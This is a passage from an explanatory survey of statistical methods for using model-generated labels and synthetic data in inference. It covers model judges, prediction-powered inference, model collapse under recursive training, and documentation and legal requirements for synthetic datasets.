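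Var(f) > 2 Cov(y, f)

The remedy is to give the judge's marks a weight λ:

ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the experts' average, and f̄_N and f̄_n are the judge's averages on the unlabelled and labelled cases. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(y, f) / (Var(f)(1 + n/N))

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the best weight as closely related to the correlation between the real and generated labels. The table applies the formula to three judges, again with 200 expert marks and 10,000 others. The expert marks alone would give a standard error of 0.035.

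| Judge | Standard error, basic | Best weight | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with experts on 90%, always errs by accepting | 0.022 | 0.82 | 0.021 |
| Agrees on 75%, errs equally in both directions | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.031 |
| Flips a coin | 0.050 | 0 | 0.035 |

A judge that agrees with experts three times out of four may sound useful, but without the weight it makes the estimate slightly worse.

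Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced this weighting to prediction-powered inference in *PPI++* and showed how to estimate λ from the data. They describe the weighted estimate as essentially never worse than one based on the real labels alone. That holds in large samples, but with few labels the estimate of λ is unreliable. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimator beats the real labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20, so a weak judge can still make the estimate worse when labels are very scarce.

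### Generated outcomes in a regression

The synthetic surrogate approach, or SynSurr, comes from genetics. A large health study may have genetic data for every participant but measurements of a particular trait for only some. Filling in the missing measurements with a model's predictions can produce false links between the trait and unrelated genes.

SynSurr uses predictions to make an estimate from measured data more precise, and never treats them as measurements. As Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe it, the researcher first regresses the predicted trait on the genetic variable for everybody and keeps the residual, the part of each prediction that the variable does not explain. Using only the people with a measured trait, the researcher then regresses that trait on both the genetic variable and the residual. The residual is unrelated to the genetic variable, so including it does not change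 the effect being estimated, but it does absorb some of the random variation in the trait. If the residual has a correlation of 0.8 with that variation and unmeasured people are plentiful, the standard error falls by about 40%.

The regression estimates the coefficient for the residual, which does the same job as λ and is near zero when the predictions are useless. SynSurr also needs a weaker assumption about who has a measurement than basic prediction-powered inference. The chance of being measured may depend on recorded characteristics, but not on the unrecorded trait once those are taken into account. Abdel-Azim and colleagues point out that methods of this kind usually reduce the error by a constant factor, but do not make it shrink faster as the real sample grows.

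### Adding generated texts

In the methods above, a model labels real cases. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also uses cases that a model has written. It starts with real texts, a few of them labelled by people. GPT-4o labels every text, then writes and labels a new text based on each one.

The partners can help even if their labels are biased. Suppose the average score is 0.63 for the partners of the labelled texts and 0.60 for the partners of all the texts. Both averages contain the same bias, so the difference suggests that the labelled texts happen to be unusual. If real scores tend to be high when their partners' scores are high, the average of the real labels is probably a little too high, and the method lowers it. It does this with the generalised method of moments, a standard econometric technique that finds the best weights for combining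 several sources of information. If the partners' scores are unrelated to the real ones, they have no effect in large samples.

Byun and colleagues tested two types of regression on four questions, such as whether hedging makes a request seem more polite. Their method had the lowest average squared error in all eight tests, with reductions of more than 50% when labels were scarce, and its confidence intervals kept valid coverage. Adding the generated texts to their method always gave better results than using generated labels alone, but adding them to a version of PPI++ did not reduce the error in five of the eight tests.

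Byun and colleagues warn that intervals may be too narrow when there are very few labels, which is also where they found the largest gains. The prompts are another possible weakness. The prompt for a labelled text's partner includes a person's annotation of the text's features, while the prompt for an unlabelled text's partner includes GPT-4o's annotation. If this difference changes what the model writes, the two groups of partners no longer share the same bias. The intervals' good coverage suggests that any such effect was small in these tests.

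### Limiting the damage

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pools real and synthetic data but limits the harm that bad synthetic data can do. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model is better than an old one and wants at most a 5% risk of a false positive, but accepts 2 percentage points more if the synthetic data are poor. The conclusion depends mainly on the p-value from the real data, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the new model were no better.

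| p-value from real data alone | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The new model is better |
| 0.05 to 0.07 | The new model is better only if the pooled data give a p-value below 0.05 |
| Above 0.07 | No evidence that the new model is better |

The synthetic data affect the result only in the middle row, so however bad they are, the risk of a false positive can't exceed 7%. The real data must still be a random sample, and the original test must be valid.

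The same guarantee limits the benefit. The developer can never detect more than an ordinary test at the 7% level would. Lowering the level of an ordinary confidence interval from 95% to 93% narrows it by only about 8%.

The method is more useful when the real sample is so small that standard methods give useless answers. Bashari and colleagues used it to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to withhold, so that on average no more than 5% of a protein would appear with a large error. With ten real proteins, the standard method withheld one entire structure. With 1,000 synthetic proteins added, their method released about 14% of that structure. About 7% of the protein then appeared with a large error, above the 5% target but below the 10% cap they had set.

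Another of their tests shows why a cap is useful. They generated realistic-looking pictures of Siberian huskies and used them to calibrate a classifier that lists several possible labels for each picture. The list should have included the right label 95% of the time, but did so only about 60%.

### No real data from the task at hand

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, which Tan and Zrnic released in June 2026, replaces real data from the current task with real data from earlier ones. Suppose experts and the judge have both scored 39 earlier chatbots. For each chatbot, the developer calculates the gap by subtracting the judge's score from the experts' score. If the new chatbot is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing about its place in the sequence makes its gap special, then its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 40. There is therefore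 a 90% chance that it lies between the second-smallest and second-largest of the earlier gaps. If those are −14 and −4 percentage points and the judge gives the new chatbot 60%, the 90% interval for the experts' score is 46% to 56%.

This interval is for the score that a sample of expert marks would have given. An interval for accuracy in the whole population has to be wider because it must also allow for sampling error. The method needs at least 39 earlier tasks to set limits for a 95% interval.

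Tan and Zrnic tested the population version on simulated survey respondents and on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models.

| Quantity estimated | Target coverage | Generated data treated as real | With the correction | Typical width of corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of social groups, 2020 US election survey | 85% | 3% | 97% | 30 points out of 100 |
| Approval of the president, own party and opposing party | 80% | 0% | 100% | 44 and 20 percentage points |
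| How often an AI model wins a comparison | 90% | 19% | 100% | 7 percentage points |

The survey intervals are valid but too wide to be very informative. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 25 points, fewer than ten real respondents would be enough to give an interval as narrow as the one in the first row. The Arena intervals are much more useful. The version for the sample score was even narrower, at about 3 percentage points, and covered 92% of the models.

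In the Arena test, however, the "history" for each model included models released after it. A developer with a new model has only older ones to compare it with, and the judge's errors may have changed. If the developer trained the new model to score well with that judge, the gap is likely to be larger than before. Tan and Zrnic did run a test in time order on presidential approval, using 40 earlier results to predict eight later ones, and all eight intervals contained the real figures. They also show how to give more weight to the most relevant earlier tasks, and prove that coverage declines gradually as the tasks become less alike.

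Huang and colleagues proposed another way to use earlier survey questions, which is to help choose how many answers to simulate. They keep this number small so that the ordinary confidence interval is wide enough to allow for the model's bias. The number can be read as how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model.

### Judges and generated test questions

A developer who evaluates a model with generated questions or a model judge can make different claims depending on the real data available.

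| Available data | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| Real questions, judge's marks only | The average mark this judge gives, not accuracy |
| Real questions, judge's marks, and expert marks for a random sample | Accuracy on questions of this kind, with a valid interval |
| Real questions, judge's marks, and earlier models that experts also marked | Accuracy, if the judge's errors on the new model resemble its earlier ones |
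| Generated questions, with expert marks for a random sample | Accuracy on questions from this generator |

Having experts mark answers to generated questions corrects the judge's mistakes, but not differences between those questions and the ones users ask. Suppose half of users' questions are hard, but only a fifth of the generated ones are, and the chatbot gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. Its real accuracy is 70%, but it will score 82% on the generated test even if experts mark every answer. The developer also needs real questions to correct for this. They could follow Byun and colleagues by generating a counterpart for each question in a large real collection and having experts mark answers to a random sample of the real ones.

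A correct overall score does not guarantee correct scores for smaller groups of questions. If 5% of the questions are about medicine, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If the error variance is the same as before, the corrected medical score would have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points. A developer who cares about medical questions should have experts mark more of them, and adjust for the extra medical questions when calculating the overall score.

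### How this differs from the agencies' checks

The statistical agencies' validation services and verification servers also use real data to judge results from synthetic data. But an agency holds all the real records, so a validated result has the full precision of the confidential file, apart from any changes made for privacy. In prediction-powered inference, nobody has measured most of the real outcomes, so the precision of the result depends on a few hundred labels and the size of the model's errors.

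The analyst can see those labels, though, while a user of agency data can't see the confidential records. When a verification server returns a low score, the user learns that a synthetic result is unreliable but doesn't get a better one. An analyst with real labels can correct the result, calculate its standard error, and read the cases the model got wrong.

Seeing the expert labels also makes it easier to misuse them. If a developer tries five judges on the same 200 answers and reports only the most favorable result, the reported 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage. The Census Bureau's limits on validation make this kind of selection harder for its users. A developer can get similar protection by choosing the judge and the analysis before looking at the expert labels, or by reserving a second random sample of labels for the final estimate.

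## Does repeated training on generated data make models worse?

Repeated training on generated data makes models worse if each new model trains only on the previous model's output, because every generation adds sampling error and nothing removes the old. If developers keep the real data and add the generated data to them, sampling error stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow. That limit assumes a good generator, and one that makes the same mistake every time can make later models less accurate even when the real data stay in the training set.

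When repeated training on generated data makes models worse, researchers call it "model collapse," a term from 2023 that papers define differently. In the "replace" workflow, which some papers call "discard," each model trains only on the latest generated data. In the "accumulate" workflow, also called "augment," each model trains on the real data plus everything generated so far.

### How sampling error builds up

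The earlier calculation for one synthetic dataset extends to any number of generations. Let θ(T) be the mean that the generator uses in generation T. The first generator trains on n real records, so θ(1) is the sample mean x̄, with variance σ²/n. In the replace workflow, the next generator trains on n records drawn from the current one:

θ(T+1) = θ(T) + e

Here e is the chance error of the n new draws. It has variance σ²/n and has nothing to do with earlier errors, so the variances add:

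Var θ(T) = Tσ²/n

In the accumulate workflow, the pool already holds Tn records with mean θ(T). The n new records have mean θ(T) + e, and the mean of the enlarged pool is

θ(T+1) = (Tθ(T) + θ(T) + e) / (T+1) = θ(T) + e/(T+1)

The new batch makes up only 1/(T+1) of the pool, so only that fraction of its error gets in. Squaring the fractions and adding them up gives

Var θ(T) = (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

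The series in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Training on the whole pool takes more compute with each generation. A developer limited to a fixed amount of compute might instead train each model on n records drawn at random from the pool. The mean of those records differs from the pool's mean by a further random error, with variance close to σ²/n, and this error carries over into the next batch. For a mean, the total error variance still levels off over the generations.

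| Generation | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate, but train on n records | Real share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.65 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 2.90 | 1% |
| Limit | None | 1.64 | 2.93 | 0% |

The middle columns give the variance as a multiple of σ²/n. The 2 and 1.25 in the second row are the single-round results from earlier.

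Accumulating data limits the error in the estimate, but software still understates that error. In Reiter's population, with n = 100, the tenth accumulated pool has 1,000 records. Software reports a standard error of 0.32 for its mean, but the true standard error is 1.24, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true mean about 38% of the time. In the replace workflow, the true standard error is much larger, at 3.16, yet coverage is slightly better, at 46%, because software calculates the standard error from only 100 records.

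Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the π²/6 limit for linear regressions in which each model generates the outcomes used to train the next. With d predictors, a model trained on real data has an excess error of σ²d/(n − d − 1) on new cases. For n = 100, d = 10 and σ = 10, this is about 11. The error grows to 112 after ten generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds 18.5 if the data accumulate.

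Dey and Donoho (2024) proved in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same limit holds far beyond linear regression. Their theorem covers exponential families (which include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions and logistic regression) and most standard estimators. In large samples, replacement multiplies the variance of every such model by T, and accumulation multiplies it by 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/T². The same multiples apply to the excess cross-entropy loss. An accumulated model is therefore always at least as precise as one trained on about 61% of the original real records.

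Dey and Donoho trace the result back to the statistical literature on synthetic data. They point out that Awan and Cai's doubled variance is the result for the second generation of this sequence, and that extending the same argument to generation T multiplies the variance by T. So three years before the term "model collapse" appeared, statisticians had worked out how quickly replacement does damage.

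For the fixed-budget version, Dey and Donoho could not find a formula that covers every estimator. They simulated a million chains of 100 generations, using the sample median to estimate a normal mean. The variance seemed to level off above the accumulate curve, but they could not tell whether it would keep rising slowly.

### Loss of spread

The calculation so far holds σ fixed. When each generation also re-estimates σ, the fitted distribution tends to narrow, for a separate reason.

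Suppose the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance, from n draws. Each estimate is the previous one multiplied by a random factor that averages exactly 1. But a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original, so a typical chain shrinks even though the average over many chains does not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/n and has a variance of about 2/n, so after T generations the logarithm of the fitted variance has moved by about

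−T/n on average, with variance 2T/n

A typical chain therefore has a variance of about σ² × exp(−T/n), or 37% of the original after n generations.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the expected squared error of the fitted variance in this process is ((1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1)σ⁴, which grows without limit. Yet they also proved that the probability that the fitted variance is below any given positive threshold approaches 1.

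Their simulation, with n = 100, a true variance of 1 and 10,000 chains, shows how both can be true. The fitted variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the chains after 100 generations, and in over 70% after 500. The logarithm approximation predicts 8% and 74%. At generation 500, the largest variance was above 10,000 and the average squared error was above 12,000. One chain with a variance of 10,000 adds about 10,000²/10,000 = 10,000 to that average, so a single chain accounted for most of it. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should define collapse by what probably happens to one chain, since nobody trains thousands of chains of language models and averages them.

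Rubin's practice of drawing parameters at random keeps the typical chain from shrinking but makes chains less stable. Suppose the agency draws the variance from its posterior distribution, using a prior that favours no particular scale. The drawn value is the estimate divided by a second random factor of the same kind. On the logarithmic scale, the two factors' averages cancel, which removes the downward drift but raises the variance of each step from 2/n to 4/n. After 500 generations with n = 100, about a quarter of chains would have a variance below 0.05 and another quarter would have a variance above 20.

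Accumulation nearly stops the loss. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that when a normal distribution's mean and variance are both re-estimated from the growing pool, the expected variance settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

That is 98.4% of the original variance for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10. The lost variance equals the mean's expected squared error, which is 1.64% of σ² for n = 100, consistent with the π²/6 limit.

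Rare cases disappear sooner than the overall spread suggests. If a category makes up one record in n, a sample of n misses it 37% of the time. In the replace workflow, a missing category can never return, and the chance of losing it rises to 84% by the tenth sample. In the accumulate workflow, the chance stays at 37% because a category that appears in the real data remains in the pool. These chances hardly depend on n, so a larger dataset protects a category of a given frequency, but even rarer categories can still be lost.

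### The language model experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Training on the real Wikipedia text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

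They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on what it wrote. They repeated the experiment five times. In one version, the training data contained no original text after the first generation. The paper reports a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The wording is ambiguous, but if it means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, the increase was 40%. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

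Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval English church towers by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

This experiment is weaker evidence about sampling error than the theory in the same paper. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, so beam search may have caused some of the narrowing. Each generation of models also produced its text in response to real Wikipedia passages, so even the first version of the experiment still used real data.

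Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that regression models remain stable if the real data are kept, and they tested whether the same holds for language models. They report that collapse no longer occurred when models trained on a mixture of real and accumulated generated data. One test was pretraining on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in that test were themselves generated.

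Kazdan and colleagues compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Over ten generations, loss on real examples kept rising when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed roughly level when it was added to the earlier data. They found the same contrast in two simpler settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. When they kept the amount of training data fixed by sampling from the accumulated pool, loss was between the levels for the other two methods in all five settings, and it usually levelled off.

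### How much data does each generation need?

A developer can also control sampling error in the replace workflow by generating more records each time. If generation T trains on n(T) records, it adds σ²/n(T) to the variance of the mean. Doubling the number every generation gives

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2σ²/n

Xu and colleagues show that the number of new records must grow faster than in proportion to T to keep the variance bounded. If generation T draws Tn new records from the latest model, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which grows without limit, though it reaches only 2.9σ²/n by the tenth generation and 5.2σ²/n by the hundredth. An accumulated pool is the same size in generation T, but its variance approaches a limit of 1.64σ²/n because its older records carry less error. Doubling the number of new records each generation would require 512 times as many in the tenth generation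 as in the first.

Adding new real data works without any growth. If a share α of each generation's n records is freshly collected and the rest come from the previous generator, the variance of the mean settles at

(σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − α)²)

This is 5.3σ²/n when a tenth of the records are real and 1.3σ²/n when half are. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) proves a related result for a broader class of models, including transformers learning from examples in their prompts. It shows that the process converges if a constant share of the data is real.

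The number of real examples matters as well as their share. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of real and generated examples. The number of real examples explained 59% of the differences in loss and their share explained 34%, each taken alone. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones helped. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always hurt, and some purely real datasets did better than mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. These tests covered one round of training on unfiltered output, a setting less favourable to generated data than the rewriting experiments described earlier.

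Real data can also help indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network collapses if it learns, directly or indirectly, from an unstable model. But a model trained only on generated data remains stable if the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources.

### What a wrong generator does

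All of these limits describe chance error. Suppose instead that each generator's mean is too high by the same amount δ, relative to the data it trained on. In the replace workflow, the bias after T generations is Tδ. In the accumulate workflow, each batch passes on 1/(T+1) of its bias, and the generator's total bias is

δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

This sum grows without limit, reaching 2.9δ after ten generations and 5.2δ after a hundred. The variance stayed bounded because its fractions were squared, but the fractions are not squared when biases add up.

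Larger samples don't reduce the bias. If δ is 0.5 in Reiter's population, the bias after ten accumulated generations is about 1.5, whether each generation has 100 records or a million. The standard error is 1.24 with 100 records, which might hide the bias, but only 0.012 with a million, so the models all give almost the same wrong answer. A constant share α of fresh real data limits the bias to δ/α, which is still 10δ when a tenth of the data are real.

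The deep generators that Decruyenaere and colleagues tested produced data whose mean differed from the real sample's mean by an amount that changed with each training run. If the direction of this error is random, the error behaves like extra variance, and accumulation keeps it bounded. If the training method always shifts the mean in the same direction, the error behaves like δ.

Kernel density estimation generates a new record by picking an existing one and adding a little noise, with variance h². If each generation's data replaces the last, the variance of the records rises by h² per generation, so the distribution spreads out instead of narrowing. If the data accumulates, the variance rises by h²/T in generation T, so it grows slowly but without limit. Kazdan and colleagues found that loss for the simplest version of this method can increase indefinitely under accumulation, though very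 slowly, and that choosing h more carefully prevents this.

Samples must grow faster to control a bias that shrinks with sample size than to control chance error. Xu and colleagues studied an estimator that is always too high by 1/√n(T). In the replace workflow, the number of records, n(T), must then grow faster than T² to keep the model near the truth. With an unbiased estimator, it needs to grow only slightly faster than T.

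Some errors appear in the first generation and don't grow when the same model is refitted to its own output. The generator for the training course, for example, gave both groups an effect of 2, when the true effects were 3 and 1. But adding generated records to the pool dilutes the real evidence. After ten generations, a better model that lets the effect differ between groups would estimate effects of 2.1 and 1.9, because only a tenth of the pooled records contain the real difference.

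### When accumulation fails

A generator that can represent the truth exactly may still collapse while the real data remain in the pool. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives conditions under which this does not happen with maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the distribution, and some standard technical conditions hold, the error stays proportional to 1/√n even as the real share of the pool falls to zero. The number of records per generation, n, has to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. Dey and Donoho had fixed the number of generations and let n grow, so their theorem does not cover the case where the real share vanishes.

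Barzilai and Shamir then built a distribution that breaks the smoothness condition. The real records are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of n records falls slightly short of 1, and the fitted parameter reflects this gap. That parameter value also places a tiny probability, about 1/(4n), on values between 2 and 3. When the model generates n new records, the chance that at least one lands there is roughly one in five. The model family includes a very narrow spike that can sit exactly on such a record and give it an extremely high likelihood, but only if the parameter becomes much larger. The second fit therefore produces a large parameter value that is far from the truth, although half its training data are real and the first fit was excellent.

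They call the construction artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions at least approximately. But their reassuring theorem also assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that training finds a stationary point of the likelihood. The constant bias δ violates those assumptions even without a spike.

Selection can narrow a distribution much faster than sampling does. In the earlier filtering example, the checker reduced the standard deviation from 10 to 7.1 in one round. If the developer refits the generator and filters again each time, the standard deviation after T rounds is 10/√(T+1), or about 3.0 after ten. Fewer than one record in a thousand is then above 10, compared with 16% of the population. Sampling error alone, with n = 100, would reduce the typical standard deviation by about 5% over ten generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive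 Synthetic Data* cites work by Qiao and colleagues (2026) that also concluded that biased selection can accelerate collapse. A good outside checker improves accuracy, however, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* treats it as a way to prevent collapse.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines how relevant variables can be lost before the final model is trained. When a dataset has thousands of variables, analysts often rank them by how strongly each is related to the outcome and keep only the top few. If a previous model generated the outcomes, the ranking reflects how much weight that model gave each variable. Once the analyst drops a relevant variable, no later model can use it, however well it is trained.

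In the simplest case, the variables are uncorrelated and each generation has fewer records than variables. If there are half as many records as variables, each true coefficient halves on average with each generation, falling to about 0.1% of its original size after ten. The ranking of variables eventually becomes random. An analyst who then uses it to keep 20 of 1,000 variables can expect to lose 98% of what the variables could have explained.

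Zhang and Chen tested three ranking methods on a dataset about riboflavin production, with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. They split the data into training and test sets 100 times. When newly generated data replaced the earlier data in each round, the chosen variables drifted away from those selected using real outcomes, and predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real outcomes. Using real outcomes for half the records helped, and adding the generated data to the earlier data generally helped more, though one of the three methods remained less stable.

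Accumulating data does not always lead to the correct ranking. Correlations between variables can make an irrelevant variable look more important than a relevant one in the pooled data, and adding records then makes the wrong ranking more certain. In the simplest noiseless case, the pooled ranking converges to the ranking that the first batch of real data could support, so accumulation preserves the information in that batch without adding to it.

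### What counts as collapse?

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in loss on real data, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, missing rare cases, merged groups or invented content. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition.

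Their clearest example is Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment with an image generator, in which generated images accumulated alongside the real ones. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the *Nature* paper's language models. In an earlier version of that experiment, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so there was a real loss of quality, but it did not keep growing.

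They also argue that the replace workflow is an unrealistic forecast of how models will be trained. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, and developers keep their old datasets and filter new ones. The leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before generated text was common. They therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss for models pretrained on web data, but they expect some rare content to disappear and think the relationship between the amount of data and performance may change.

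This case is strong for pretraining by large developers, where the evidence from regressions, theory and small language models agrees. Much of that evidence comes from papers with overlapping authors, many of them at Stanford, but Barzilai and Shamir independently reached a compatible result.

The opposing case holds even if the original web data is kept. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the real one, and shows for regression models that the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. One round of the biased-mean example shows why. If a fifth of the records have a mean that is too high by δ, the fitted mean is too high by δ/5, however many records a developer adds in the same proportion. That error isn't collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition,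 because it is bounded.

Replacement is also more plausible outside pretraining. A team that fine-tunes a model on another model's answers, then publishes its own model's answers for the next team to use, has no original human answers to keep. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that critics could say they neglect settings other than pretraining, or argue that it is better to be cautious than to discover too late that the web has filled with poor text.

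Their argument about timescales is limited in a similar way. In a simple model where each generation resamples a fixed set of possible outcomes, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of records times the entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. They calculate that, with the amount of text on the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But that is the time until almost all outcomes have disappeared, and rare ones can disappear much sooner. A category expected to appear once in the dataset has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next sample.

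As of March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting whether old data is kept or discarded to any measure of collapse other than average loss. Average loss can stay almost level while rare categories vanish, because they contribute little to it. To detect this, a developer has to test each generation of the model on real examples of those categories, collected before the models stopped producing them.

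## What should be recorded about generated data?

A developer can keep real data apart from generated data only if someone has recorded which is which. Users of a single generated dataset also need records, because the file doesn't show how its makers produced it. Suppose a synthetic file has k = 10,000 records with a standard deviation of 10, and a user wants a 95% interval for the mean. Ordinary software gives ±0.20, but even with a good generator, the right interval depends on two facts that are not in the file.

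| Real records (n) | Generator's parameters | Right 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fixed at their estimates | ±0.28 |
| 500 | Fixed at their estimates | ±0.90 |
| 500 | Drawn at random | ±1.25 |

The agencies' other findings also imply things that a record should contain.

| What to record | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|
| The real source, its size n and its sampling design | More synthetic records can't remove the real sample's error |
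| The generator, with the variables and interactions it modelled | A relationship missing from the generator is missing from the data |
| Whether the parameters were fixed or drawn, which values are real, k and m | The variance rule depends on all of these |
| The variance rule | Most users won't derive it themselves |
| Each filter, and how many records it removed | Filtering changes the distribution |
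| Analyses tested against real data, with the results | Validity for one analysis doesn't imply validity for another |
| Uses ruled out | Users can't see what the generator left out |

In the training-course example, a note that the generator left out the interaction between course and group would have warned analysts not to compare the two groups. The test results should include failures. A user of the SIPP Synthetic Beta who read only that medians matched well would not expect the effect of the minimum wage on teenagers' wages to disappear in the synthetic data.

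### What official guidance asks for

The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024) covers much of this list. Data creators should report the number of units and variables in the original data, the generation technique, the software version, the random seeds, any quality metrics and the known inaccuracies. They should also say who can use the data and for what purpose. If they can't share their code, they should explain why.

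The standard has no field for the variance rule, or for whether the parameters were fixed or drawn. Its example quality checks compare distributions, correlations and statistical similarity, which mostly measure general utility. A creator could therefore complete every section, and a user still could not tell which of the three intervals above to use.

Recording the seeds lets other people reproduce a file exactly, but publishing them can compromise privacy. If an agency added noise to protect privacy, anyone with the code and the seed could regenerate that noise and subtract it, so the agency should keep that seed secret.

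Other official guidance is more general. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote a starter guide for statistical offices, *Synthetic data for official statistics* (2022). Its methods chapter advises the maker of a synthetic file to consider which analytical value to preserve and how much disclosure risk is acceptable. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* treats the intended use as a primary factor in how to construct the data, and calls for accountability so that people use the data only for that purpose. An office that follows this advice has already made the decisions that users need to know about, so writing them down adds little work. Turner and colleagues are stricter, saying that any office releasing a public synthetic file for inference should clearly limit it to analyses that are certain to give valid conclusions.

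The UK Data Service also wants the word "synthetic" in the title of every collection and the prefix "synth_" on every variable name. The prefix stays with the data when a user copies a few columns into another file. Without labels, people may mistake synthetic records for real ones, or think someone has leaked a confidential file. The LMU Open Science Center's *Publishing and using synthetic data* recommends labelling the file name and documentation as well, but points out that a malicious user can remove the labels. Text has no variable names, so a developer has to store the label in a separate field and preserve it when splitting, merging or reformatting the documents.

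There is no agreed privacy standard to cite. *Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from an industry group at the engineering association IEEE, finds no universal threshold for calling a synthetic dataset anonymous and recommends starting work on a formal standard. Until one exists, data holders can at least record which attacks they tested and what those attacks revealed.

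Users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta can look up the number of datasets and the results of the comparison with the real data, but the Census Bureau withheld some details of the generator for privacy. Users may therefore be unable to predict whether a new analysis will work. An agency in this position could list the variables and interactions in each model without publishing the fitted coefficients, since the list would usually reveal much less about individuals than the coefficients would.

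### Datasheets and provenance labels

Machine learning researchers have their own documentation formats. In a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which tasks it is unsuitable for. Data cards, a later format from Google researchers, present similar information in a structured summary. Both have room for most of the agencies' fields, but they were designed mainly for collected data, so a developer could answer the standard questions without giving the size of the real sample used to build a generator.

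Provenance standards such as C2PA attach a signed record of a file's origin and editing history to the file. The record can show that a model produced an image, but not whether a collection of such images is suitable for a particular use. Like other labels, it can be lost when someone copies the content.

Many developers publish little documentation of any kind. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found that only 44.2% of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, the usual document describing a model.

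### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data and has four required items:

- whether synthetic data were "created by the provider or on their behalf to train the model"
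- the type of data, such as text or images
- "the general-purpose AI model(s) used to generate the synthetic data", if they are on the market, with links to their own summaries where available
- "information about other AI models" used for this purpose, including the provider's own unreleased models

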